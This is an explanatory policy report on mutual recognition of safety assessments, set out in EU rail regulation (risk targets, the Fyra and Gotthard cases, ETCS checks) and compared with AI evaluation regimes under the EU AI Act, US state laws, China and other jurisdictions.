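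The European Commission's risk regulation says that such a report "shall not be called into question by any other assessment body" assessing the same system. However, recognition depends on showing that the unit will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the French assessment used equivalent risk acceptance criteria.

**Functional conditions** concern what the unit does and what it connects to. If the French locomotive had a separate emergency brake valve but the new locomotive relies entirely on the electronic unit, the same failure would be much more dangerous in the new locomotive. The French report would not show whether the unit is safe enough there.

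**Operational conditions** include speed, load, gradients, maintenance, and how staff use and test the equipment. A unit that worked well on flat lines in northern France may have to control the brakes for much longer on the descent from the Brenner Pass, between Austria and Italy.

**Environmental conditions** include temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference. If the French assessment covered temperatures down to −25 °C, it would probably be enough for most of Germany but not for winter in the far north of Sweden.

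**Risk acceptance criteria** are the levels or tests people use to judge whether a risk is tolerable. If the French assessor accepted one dangerous failure in a million hours and Austria expects no more than one in a billion, "acceptable" means different things in the two countries. Unlike the conditions of use, which have to be the same, the criteria only have to be equivalent.

The Austrian assessor can check all this only if the French assessor and the supplier wrote down their assumptions. This is one reason the regulation requires the report to include its scope and limitations, and the supplier to document assumptions about how others will install, operate and maintain the unit.

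If the conditions match, the clause requires the Austrian assessor to accept the French conclusion, even if it would have done the analysis differently. As a safeguard, a national safety authority can ask for additional checks if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. A notified body that has to rely on the risk assessment can also object, but it must justify and document its doubts.

### One failure in a billion hours

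Under the regulation, the manufacturer can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways. It can follow an established code of practice, such as a recognised standard for designing axles. It can compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe in service. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly. The assessment body can check how the manufacturer applied its method but can't tell it which one to choose.

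A manufacturer can't automatically reuse a comparison with an existing system in another country, because the existing system must still qualify for approval there. An explicit risk estimate requires someone to decide how low the risk must be, and countries may disagree.

The first version of the regulation, in 2009, contained one common figure for failures that could cause a catastrophic accident. In October 2010 the Commission asked the agency to work on additional criteria. It took so long to check that these would not reduce safety that the Commission issued the 2013 version without them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) finally added them, partly to make it easier for countries to recognise each other's assessments. There are now two targets:

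| Accident that the failure could directly cause | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: typically affects many people and kills more than one | 1 in 1,000,000,000 operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) |
| Critical: typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 1 in 10,000,000 operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a fleet of 1,000 locomotives that each run for 5,000 hours a year accumulates 5 million hours annually. In that fleet, a function that just meets the stricter target would fail about once every 200 years, and one that just meets the other target would fail about once every two years, although not every failure would lead to an accident.

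The targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, including those controlled by software, but not to purely mechanical parts such as wheels. They apply only where a failure could cause the accident on its own. If another safeguard would normally prevent the accident, the manufacturer can use a less demanding target, provided it shows that overall safety is the same.

No one can test a brake unit for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the reliability of its parts. Suppose the unit has two channels, and either one can order an emergency stop. The emergency stop fails only if both channels develop a hidden fault between one test and the next. Each channel develops such a fault once in 200,000 operating hours on average, and the unit tests itself every 24 operating hours.

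The chance that a particular channel fails between two tests is 24 ÷ 200,000, or 0.00012. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail between the same two tests is 0.00012 × 0.00012, or 0.0000000144. Dividing by 24 gives an hourly rate of 0.6 failures per billion hours. A locomotive that can't stop could hit a passenger train, so the stricter target applies, and the unit meets it.

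Suppose France and Austria had no common target. If France had a looser limit than Austria and allowed one failure in 100 million hours, the supplier might have stopped its analysis once it had demonstrated that level, and Austria would need more evidence. If Austria set its limit in deaths per train-kilometre, comparing the two limits would require assumptions about speeds, passenger numbers and the severity of accidents. With a common target, Austria can use both the French calculation and the French conclusion. The Austrian assessor still has to check that the conditions of use are the same, but doesn't have to decide again what level of safety is acceptable.

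The conditions can change the answer even when the equipment and the target stay the same. If the new locomotive's operator plans to run the self-test only once every 168 hours, the same calculation gives 4.2 failures in a billion hours, more than four times the limit. The French report could be correct and still not justify using the unit this way.

The calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently. If both run the same software, a single programming error could disable them together, and multiplying their failure rates would greatly understate the risk. The regulation therefore requires the manufacturer not only to meet the numerical target but also to control design and software errors through suitable safety and quality processes. An assessor who receives the report from another country has to trust those processes as well as the calculation.

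The European Commission made the common figures the strictest targets that a country can require for mutual recognition. A country can still set stricter targets through a national rule if it needs them to maintain its existing level of safety.

The numbers are simple but hard to apply, because engineers have to decide whether an accident is a credible result of a failure, and whether it would be catastrophic or critical. ERA's *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) runs to 139 pages. ERA acknowledged in its *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (2025) that the rail sector also "still struggles" with the wider risk method after 20 years of EU legislation. The agency wanted to remove ambiguities from the regulation and provide better training, with concrete examples in engineers' own languages, but did not propose changing the basic process. The Commission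 has since presented member states with a draft mandate for a review, according to *Rapport RISC 109* by Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

### What would work without a common legal system

The obligation to accept another country's work depends on EU law. The regulations apply directly in every member state, so an assessment body that rejects a valid foreign report without good reason is breaking the law. If countries disagree about what "equivalent" criteria or a "substantial" safety risk means, the EU's Court of Justice can give an interpretation that binds all of them. ERA warns in its guidelines that they are not binding and that only the court can give such an interpretation.

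ERA's power to authorise a locomotive for Italy also comes from EU law, as do the deadlines and the right of appeal. Countries outside the EU could make similar promises in a treaty, but they would have to create their own way of settling disputes. Switzerland is not in the EU, but it has agreed by treaty to apply equivalent rules to much of its rail system, and ERA has issued guidance on recognising Swiss vehicle authorisations.

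People could copy other parts of the system, its working methods, without a treaty. ERA publishes a standard template for safety assessment reports, which helps readers in other countries find the scope, limitations and conclusions. AI evaluators could do the same, recording which version of a model they tested, which safeguards were active and what they did not examine. Authorities could also keep a shared log of problems, agree at the start which version of a test to use, and limit a second assessment to whatever differs from the first. They could require a reason for repeating a test, though without a court this would depend on goodwill.

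A common numerical target would be harder to copy. Experts can propose a number, but governments have to agree that it represents an acceptable risk. Adding the second target in rail took nearly five years, even with a common legislature. Rail engineers could at least define a brake failure and count the hours a locomotive runs. For an AI model, evaluators would first have to agree what counts as a dangerous failure, and whether to count failures per conversation, per task or per attempted misuse.

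## Where differing national rules and weak assessments held rail back

European countries had a common legislature and a common court for rail, but mutual recognition still had problems. Dutch officials relied on certificates for a high-speed train that failed within weeks. Switzerland imposed its own rules on freight wagons that the rest of Europe accepted, and lost in court. Trains with the EU's common signalling equipment have to pass extra tests on one network after another.

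### The Fyra high-speed train

The Italian company AnsaldoBreda built the Fyra V250 to run at high speed between Amsterdam and Brussels. It won the contract in 2004 and was due to deliver the trains in 2007, but they did not enter service until 9 December 2012, according to *Vehicle Authorisation after political investigation & safe integration in the Netherlands* (2017), a presentation by van Herwaarden, an inspector at the Dutch transport inspectorate. Within six weeks, faults had left too few trains available, and one train had lost a plate in wintry weather in Belgium. Rail UK's *SNCB scraps Fyra V250 order* reports that an investigation blamed ice build-up for parts falling off the undersides of several trains.

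The service stopped in January 2013. At the end of May the Belgian railway gave up on the trains, calling their quality "inadequate", and the Dutch railway followed a few days later. In March 2014 AnsaldoBreda agreed to take them all back.

The inspectorate had authorised the Fyra in July 2012, and the train's file looked complete. The notified body, Lloyd's Register, had certified the signalling equipment, the rolling stock and the power supply. A designated body had certified the train against Dutch national rules, with some restrictions. Another assessor had reported on how the train and track would work together, and the company that runs the Dutch tracks had given its advice.

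The Dutch parliament held public hearings on the Fyra trains. A hearing transcript from the Tweede Kamer (2015), the parliament's lower house, records that AnsaldoBreda had hired Lloyd's Register and that the certification was the basis for allowing the train onto Dutch tracks. This arrangement was normal under EU law. But NRC's *Fyra's not inspected separately* (2015) reported from the hearings that nobody had inspected the trains individually, that the checks were mainly paperwork, and that people had ignored signs of trouble during manufacture.

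The inquiry reported in October 2015 that the inspectorate "blindly trusts" the notified body and should pay more attention to the train and less to the process. It also criticised the Dutch railway, which had decided in March 2012 to start running the trains that December although it was still worried about their quality and had no alternative if they failed. The responsible junior minister, Wilma Mansveld, resigned after the report came out, according to Railway Gazette's *State Secretary replaced after damning Fyra report*.

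The inspectorate argued that the train complied fully with EU and national law on the day it was authorised. If so, the law allowed a train that could not cope with a northern European winter, and checking the certificates more closely would not have helped. But if the trains were built worse than designed, somebody needed to inspect the trains themselves. Both may be true. Van Herwaarden, whom the inquiry had questioned, said its recommendations had only a "more or less causal relation" to what went wrong with the Fyra.

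The inspectorate could also point to EU guidance from 2014, which states that national authorities "should not repeat any of the checks" in the verification procedure. The guidance makes sense, since a second full assessment would defeat the purpose of having notified bodies. But an authority that doesn't repeat the checks needs another way to find out whether the assessor did them well.

The inquiry recommended closer monitoring of notified bodies, a ban on their working as consultants, and more cooperation between national authorities. The Dutch government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations in May 2016. The inspectorate now examines the certification process in more depth, meets the specialists involved, and attends some of the notified body's audits of production. This is a reasonable compromise, because the inspectors see some of the notified body's work for themselves without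 redoing it.

They also found weaknesses in how companies used the EU's method for assessing risk. In 2016 the inspectorate targeted 30 companies for an audit. Most knew and used the method, but one consultant believed he was an assessment body although he had no certificate. One company said it had not used the method because it did not know the project's risks. Van Herwaarden acknowledged that some people at the inspectorate did not understand the method either.

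The Fyra case illustrates the risk of relying on a foreign evaluator's certificate for an AI model without knowing what the evaluator examined. A developer might pay for tests of an early version of a model and then release a later one, just as the trains that entered service could differ from the design in the file. Under mutual recognition, every country that accepted the certificate would be relying on tests of the wrong version.

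### Switzerland's rules after the Gotthard derailment

Mutual recognition has worked longest for freight wagons, yet they caused one of the sharpest recent disputes. On 10 August 2023 a freight train derailed in the Gotthard Base Tunnel under the Swiss Alps. Swissinfo's *Europe tightens freight wagon rules after Gotthard rail accident* reports that the accident caused CHF 150 million in damage and closed one of the tunnel's tubes for more than a year. A wheel had overheated and broken after cracks had grown in it over a long period.

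Most wagons brake by pressing blocks against the running surface of the wheel, which heats the wheel. Swiss investigators concluded that the problem was systematic and could affect any wheel with composite brake blocks. Almost every freight wagon in Switzerland now has these blocks, which are quieter than the old cast-iron ones.

Switzerland first sought a common European response. Its Federal Office of Transport asked ERA to start a procedure in the Joint Network Secretariat, where national authorities and the rail industry agree on measures after an accident. In July 2024 this group recommended visual checks for cracks and a minimum diameter of 864 millimetres for the type of wheel that had broken and for comparable types. The minimum had already risen from 840 to 860 millimetres in 2019.

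The Swiss Federal Office of Transport and the group disagreed about which wheels were comparable. The office's *Measures relating to the safety of freight wagons* (2025) reports that the office proposed four more types and the group accepted one. The group rejected two because they did not match on one criterion, but a cracked wheel then found at Domodossola in Italy suggested that those types were also at risk. The group left out the fourth because it was for loads of 20 tonnes rather than 22.5. The office objected that the relevant parts, the rim and the disc inside it, were identical.

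In May 2025 the Swiss investigators recommended extending the precautions to all wheels with composite blocks. Their office says it had no response from ERA. Meanwhile the Swiss railway SBB announced that it would gradually stop carrying wagons with LL blocks, one kind of composite block. Without an official rule, each railway might have set its own rules.

On 11 September 2025 the office therefore ordered its own measures. It applied the 864-millimetre minimum to more wheel types, required regular inspections, and told railways to tap the wheels with a hammer and listen for cracks. Maintenance companies estimated that they could inspect only about 20% of the wagons by the first deadline, the end of the year, so the office gave them another year for the inspections.

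Its revised order, issued on 23 October, required inspections of wagons with LL blocks every 50,000 or 100,000 kilometres, depending on wheel size, and of wagons with the other common kind of composite block every 100,000 or 200,000 kilometres. A railway also had to have proof of the inspection before it took a wagon onto the Swiss network.

The office argued that waiting was too dangerous. Freight and passenger trains share Switzerland's crowded tracks, and some freight routes pass through densely populated areas, so a derailment could lead to a collision or release dangerous chemicals. The office admitted that it lacked the data to set exact inspection intervals, but did not expect Europe to agree on measures that would remove the risk soon. It also argued that its duty to supervise safety covered every vehicle on Swiss tracks, whether the office, a foreign authority or ERA had authorised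 it.

Wagon owners replied that the office was destroying the system that let their vehicles cross borders. The International Union of Wagon Keepers warned of "a meltdown in European rail freight traffic", according to Transport Journal's *UIP criticizes Swiss wagon rules* (2025). Ermewa, GATX and VTG, three of Europe's largest wagon-leasing companies, went to court, as Raimondi reported in *Ermewa, GATX and VTG to take Swiss Office of Transport to court* (2025).

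Their objections appear in the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *A-8992/2025, A-7816/2025, A-7842/2025* (2026). One owner argued that the office could supervise compliance with rules but not make new ones, and that the measures broke Switzerland's treaty obligations and lacked a sufficient scientific basis. It said there were too few workshops, specialist staff and locomotives to carry out the measures in time. It also cited the Joint Network Secretariat's estimate that the Swiss measures would cost €500 million to €1 billion a year more across Europe than the group's own recommendations.

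That annual figure is several times the damage from the 2023 accident. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss office, which was mainly worried about a future accident that killed people. But it shows why the owners wanted evidence that the extra inspections would prevent such an accident.

The court suspended the order in November 2025, so owners did not have to comply while the case continued. It overturned the measures on 18 August 2026. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Safety measures on rail freight transport need to be reviewed* (2026) explains that the measures departed from the EU's harmonised rules on wagons, which are binding under Swiss railway law. Switzerland's treaty with the EU and its own law allow national safety requirements in certain cases, but the office had not followed the required procedure. The court sent the matter back to the office. The parties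 could still appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

By then the office had won much of the technical argument. On 7 August 2026 the Joint Network Secretariat tightened its recommendations for wagons to one inspection every 50,000 to 300,000 kilometres, depending on the type of wheel. The previous interval was 660,000 kilometres. Another derailment had also strengthened the Swiss case. A freight train derailed near Rosenheim in Germany on 31 December 2025, and investigators found that a wheel disc had broken, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Zwischenbericht* (2026).

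Switzerland intends to adopt the new recommendations and is working out how to make them binding. The office's director wants the industry to apply them immediately rather than from 2028. They are not binding on their own, but ERA told the office in February 2026 that companies that ignore the group's recommendations must prove to national authorities that their alternative measures are at least as safe.

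This point came almost exactly three years after the accident. The Swiss office's defiance probably made the European group move faster, and its director thinks so. But the court's objection was serious. If every authority could add rules whenever it judged a risk too high, a wagon owner could never know where its wagons would be allowed to run.

### Extra tests for the common signalling system

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) combines the European Train Control System (ETCS) with a common radio system. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026) points out that, under the common specification, a certified train should be able to run on any certified line "with no additional verifications".

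Two certified pieces of equipment can still fail to work together. Notified bodies check the equipment on the train and the equipment beside the track separately. But the specifications leave manufacturers some freedom in design, the companies that run the tracks build their systems differently, and suppliers may interpret the same requirement differently. Track companies therefore ask for compatibility checks, which test a particular train's equipment with the equipment on a particular part of the network.

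ERA calls these checks a temporary measure and wants laboratories to do them where possible. Track companies had to submit their first sets of checks by January 2020. The EU revised the specification in 2023, and according to the text on EUR-Lex, the revision "phases out the need for compatibility checks". Three years later, 16 countries still had their own processes, according to Global Railway Review's *ETCS compatibility checks can stall a rollout for months*.

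In July 2026 four associations jointly asked for changes. They represented wagon and locomotive lessors, freight operators, railway companies and the companies that run the tracks, so they included both those who demand the tests and those who pay for them. AERRL, ERFA, CER and EIM's *Position Paper on ETCS System Compatibility Checks (ESC)* (2026) accepted that the tests were useful for finding problems early and that immediate abolition was unrealistic. It objected that some countries required minimal checks while others required long lists of tests, sometimes repeated for each vehicle and project.

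These tests take up scarce track time and specialist staff while the trains stand idle. They also make investment riskier, because a train that has already passed may need another check if a track company changes its equipment. Railways that adopt ERTMS early can pay repeatedly for the same kind of test, while those that wait benefit from combinations others have already tested.

The associations proposed an EU-wide register of completed tests. For each test, the register would record the software or hardware version, the purpose and the result. Track companies would have to accept existing evidence when the equipment was technically comparable. They could introduce a new type of check only for a risk that nothing else covered, and the check would be automatically reviewed within three years. Laboratory tests would come before tests on the track, although the associations admitted that building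 and maintaining an accurate digital copy of a network might not be feasible everywhere.

Abolishing a check can create paperwork for a railway whose trains have already passed it. CER explains that the list of checks a train has passed forms part of its approved type, so adding or removing one can require a new version of the type or a new authorisation.

The Commission has given ERA a mandate to simplify the checks. By September 2026 ERA had sent a questionnaire and started a workshop, but nobody had adopted any of the five groups of proposals or published a timetable. The work is becoming more urgent because only 10% of the main trans-European network and 19% of EU rail vehicles had ETCS at the end of 2024. Germany alone still has to equip 13,000 locomotives and powered trains.

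AI evaluators could face a similar problem when a company builds another developer's model into its product. Separate tests of the model and the product's software may both be sound without showing how the two behave together. A register of tested combinations would be useful here too, provided it recorded the exact versions.

### Formal routes for settling disputes

Under the EU's 2016 rail laws, a country that wants a new national rule must normally send a draft to ERA and the Commission before adopting it. ERA examines whether the rule is justified. If ERA objects and the country insists, ERA gives its reasons in an opinion. If the country goes ahead without a good enough answer, the Commission can order it to change or repeal the rule.

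After an accident this could take too long, so a country can apply an urgent preventive rule immediately, then notify it and let ERA examine it. The authority can act quickly, but it does not have the final say. Switzerland has its own version of the procedure under its treaty with the EU, so the Swiss court considered how the office had introduced the wheel rules as well as whether they were sensible.

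Disputes about a particular train instead go through ERA's own review and its Board of Appeal. A manufacturer can challenge ERA's decision in the EU's courts only after using that procedure.

If a country breaks EU rail law, the Commission can start proceedings by sending a formal letter, followed by a reasoned opinion. It can finally take the country to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines if the country ignores its judgment. The threat is powerful, but the process is slow. One of the 13 cases over incomplete national legislation was still open in May 2025, more than four years after the last deadline for the new system.

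| Dispute | Route | Who has the final say | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country proposes a new rule | ERA examines the draft | Commission, subject to the EU courts | The country normally waits |
| A country needs a rule urgently | It adopts the rule, then ERA examines it | Commission, subject to the EU courts | The rule applies |
| ERA refuses a train, or disagrees with a national authority | Board of Appeal | EU courts | The train usually waits |
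| A country breaks EU law | Commission proceedings | Court of Justice | The national practice may continue |
| A train fails a compatibility check and the parties disagree about why | Negotiation | Nobody | The train usually waits |

The last row shows a serious gap. Global Railway Review found that ERA's document governing the compatibility checks has no procedure for resolving disputes. The manufacturer and the track company have to agree between themselves who must fix the problem, who pays and how long it will take. The track company is in a stronger position because it already has a working railway, while the manufacturer has a customer waiting for a train.

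In all these disputes delay still usually hurts the company more than the authority, so a right of appeal may not be worth using.

### Delays and overloaded assessors

CER cites a 2025 survey in which authorising an existing trainset after an upgrade with ERTMS took between one and four years. This includes preparing documents for the notified, designated and assessment bodies, as well as the application. CER says the trains cannot carry passengers during this time, so the operator loses revenue.

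ERA's own part consistently takes five months, which is about a tenth of a four-year case and less than half of a one-year case. Making ERA faster would help, but most of the time goes on work before the application. The figures don't show how much of that work would be necessary under any system. A railway would have to test new signalling equipment even if only one country were involved.

If a train can't meet a common specification, the railway can ask for an exemption, but this is slow too. The law limits one stage to four months, and CER estimates that the whole process takes about a year. Approving another train of an existing type is much quicker. ERA now takes three working days on average, down from five, although CER complains that operators still have to plan for the legal maximum of a month.

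CER reports that assessors are often overloaded. Railways struggle to book them, and some assessors turn down new work. This pushes up prices, and some companies abandon improvements because they can't get them assessed. AI evaluation has a similar shortage of specialists, so requiring an approved evaluator for every model could cause delays before it improved safety.

Like UNIFE, CER wants authorities to trust the assessors' certificates and audit the assessors periodically, rather than repeat their checks. The Dutch inquiry into the Fyra trains recommended almost the opposite. Companies that pay for the checks have more reason to notice duplication than to notice the problems a second check catches.

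The shortage of assessors also weakens CER's argument. A busy assessor is more likely to miss something, and a customer who has waited months for a slot may not want to start again with a stricter assessor. Audits could replace many of the second checks, but only if the auditors sometimes examine finished trains and the original test results, because an audit of the assessor's paperwork could miss the same kinds of problems as the Fyra authorisation did.

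National authorities have to answer for accidents on their own networks, and this affects how they see the problem. After the inquiry, the Dutch inspectorate decided that it should do more than check compliance with legislation. The Swiss office considered itself obliged to act when European measures seemed inadequate. Neither authority rejected cooperation, and the Swiss office had asked for the European procedure, but both still wanted to be able to examine the basis for another body's approval.

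The Commission's evaluation of ERA, adopted in November 2025, is more favourable to the shared system than CER's complaints are. According to Railway News' *ERA & EU Rail* (2025), the Commission concluded that ERA had made the sector more effective and efficient, and the organisations it consulted agreed that countries could not achieve the same benefits separately. But the EU had given ERA much more work without increasing its resources to match. The Commission also found that ERA needed to streamline its authorisation procedures and improve its online portal to achieve the savings expected from the 2016 reforms.

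The Commission said it would propose a revised law on ERA by 2026. It had told CER that it intended to review the law in the first half of that year and would look for ways to simplify it without compromising safety. In November 2026, according to ALLRAIL, the transport commissioner was still promising to strengthen ERA within the next year. The 2016 law remains in force, and any replacement will need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The last major reform took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and ERA authorised its first trains another three years after that.

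## Comparing what each jurisdiction requires AI evaluations to show

Rail authorities could compare their national rules because each country had rules about the same parts of a train. AI laws differ more in what they cover. The EU regulates some AI systems as products and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Three American states require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. China requires tests of the answers that chatbots give the public, while Britain has no law requiring anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

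| Jurisdiction | Required evaluation | Who does it | Measured against | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | The AI Act's requirements, usually through standards | The provider can't lawfully sell a system that fails |
| EU: the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Risk levels that the developer sets and justifies | The Commission can impose fines or restrict the model |
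| California | Assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer's own published framework | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | The developer | The developer's own published framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | The developer's framework and the law's other duties | The developer publishes the audit report |
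| US federal government | None in general; voluntary testing | Government testers | No public pass mark | No fixed legal consequence |
| UK | None; voluntary testing | AI Security Institute | No pass mark | Findings, but no licence |
| China | Security assessment of generative AI services for the public | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | A national standard with pass rates | The regulator can keep the service off the market |
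| South Korea | Risk assessment of systems trained with very large amounts of computing | The developer | A general duty to identify, assess and reduce risks | The ministry can order corrections |

### High-risk systems and their missing standards

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it has a sensitive use, such as choosing between job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, kept records, made human oversight possible, and made the system accurate, robust and secure.

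For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does the whole assessment itself. For example, a company that sells recruitment software checks its own product and signs a declaration. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products whose own legislation already requires an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to hire a notified body just because its product contains AI.

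A word like "accurate" gives an assessor little to test. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains how harmonised standards supply the missing detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for particular parts of the law. Independent consultants check an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means an authority must start by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers, although it can still prove otherwise. A provider can use a different method, but must then justify it from scratch.

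Published standards matter for mutual recognition because, without them, a foreign assessor has to guess what a European official would accept.

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but they are still incomplete, partly for technical reasons. Standards rely on different laboratories getting consistent results when they follow the same method, but the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and developers keep updating it. Bisconti and Galisai also argue that a general AI standard cannot set meaningful error limits for every use. A miss rate that is fine for moderating online comments could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and records, with separate error limits for each sector.

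The European Union's second stated reason for postponing the rules was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and systems for assessment. The duties for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market when their duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

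When rail standards were late, countries could fall back on their old national approvals. Most AI systems have no earlier approval procedure, so the delay in AI standards means that companies can sell the systems without these checks. The delay could also create more work for notified bodies, because a provider of a biometric system must use one unless it follows the standards, which it can't do until they exist.

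### Foreign assessors under Article 39

Under *Article 39* of the AI Act, a body from outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which include independence, staffing and technical competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

The European Commission's *Recital 127* gives the reasoning, but a recital only explains a law and does not create duties by itself. It cites the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, and says the Commission should "actively explore" ways to recognise foreign assessments and should pursue agreements with other countries.

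No EU mutual recognition agreement appears to cover the AI Act. The EU's agreements with countries including the United States, Japan and Switzerland each list the product laws they cover, and most were written long before the Act. There is also little urgency, since the duties for high-risk systems don't start for another year.

An agreement would be useful but narrow. It would let a Japanese laboratory, for example, check a face-recognition system for the European market, but only against EU requirements, not Japanese ones. Each notified body would also be limited to the products, biometric uses and AI techniques it is competent to assess, as described by codes introduced in the 2026 amendment. A body qualified to assess medical devices could not automatically assess emotion-recognition software.

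Article 39 doesn't apply to frontier-model evaluations, because the AI Act gives notified bodies no role in evaluating general-purpose models. Even if Britain and the EU signed an agreement, a report by the AI Security Institute on a model's hacking ability would not count as a conformity assessment.

The two sets of rules overlap in one case, where a frontier developer uses its own model to build a service that identifies people by their faces. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that this high-risk system needs before sale, and the Commission must give the work to notified bodies. A foreign body authorised under Article 39 could perhaps do it, but it would assess how the service identifies people, not whether the underlying model could attack a power station.

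### What the Code of Practice asks for instead

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

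The Code's chapter on safety names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For cyberattacks, a developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. It defines levels of capability that would make the model more dangerous, and explains what it will do if the model reaches them.
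2. It tests the model, with enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could get out of it.
3. It works out how an attacker could turn those capabilities into harm, and estimates the risk.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
5. It sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model.

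The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any.

These outside evaluators do not have to be notified bodies, so a developer could include a British or American test report in its own file for the AI Office. This is probably the easiest way for a foreign evaluation to enter the EU system today, and it needs no treaty. But the AI Office doesn't have to accept the report's conclusions.

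Following the Code doesn't change that. The European Union states in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. If the Commission finds a code adequate, developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would give them the stronger protection of a presumption, but none exists yet.

### Three similar laws in American states

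California, New York and Illinois all regulate the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but none of the three state laws covers it, so its developer may have no state-mandated assessment to send to Europe.

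The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not name any test or set a maximum score. It makes developers liable for breaking their own frameworks, so the legal effect of an evaluation result depends mainly on what the developer promised to do about it.

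New York began with a more demanding bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the bill's text with one much closer to California's and dropped the ban on releasing such models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had already removed a duty to hire outside auditors.

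New York's law is now easier to recognise as equivalent to California's, but largely because it requires less. This is the lowest common denominator that Howell and Ifayemi warned about. The two laws still differ in some ways. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include, and the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements.

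Illinois, which passed its law in July 2026, is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version passed between chambers, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

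But the Illinois auditor examines the company, reporting whether it has substantially complied with the law and assessing its internal controls. Nothing requires the auditor to test the model. A British evaluation and an Illinois audit can't replace each other, because the evaluation could show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether its developer followed its own rules, and the audit could show that the developer followed its rules without showing what the model can do.

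### The national governments

The American federal government has relied on voluntary testing. In July 2026, Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reported that an executive order required the administration to produce a voluntary framework by 1 August. The government has more influence than "voluntary" suggests, as the White House's intervention over British testing showed in September. But a foreign regulator comparing requirements would find no federal law that specifies what a frontier model must show.

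The same is true of Britain, so other countries might want to recognise British evaluations, but Britain has no legal requirement that foreign evaluations could help meet.

China's requirements include numerical thresholds. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a company should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

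These pass marks are much clearer than anything in the Western laws, but they mostly concern the content a model produces, so a model could pass easily and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems. The risks covered include discrimination and breaches of privacy, which other countries also worry about, and violations of "core socialist values", which other countries don't test for.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report to the science ministry on how they have done so. The computing threshold is similar to California's, which helps in comparing the two laws. However, a general duty to assess risk could mean a week of automated tests or six months of specialist work.

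### Recognition clauses already in law

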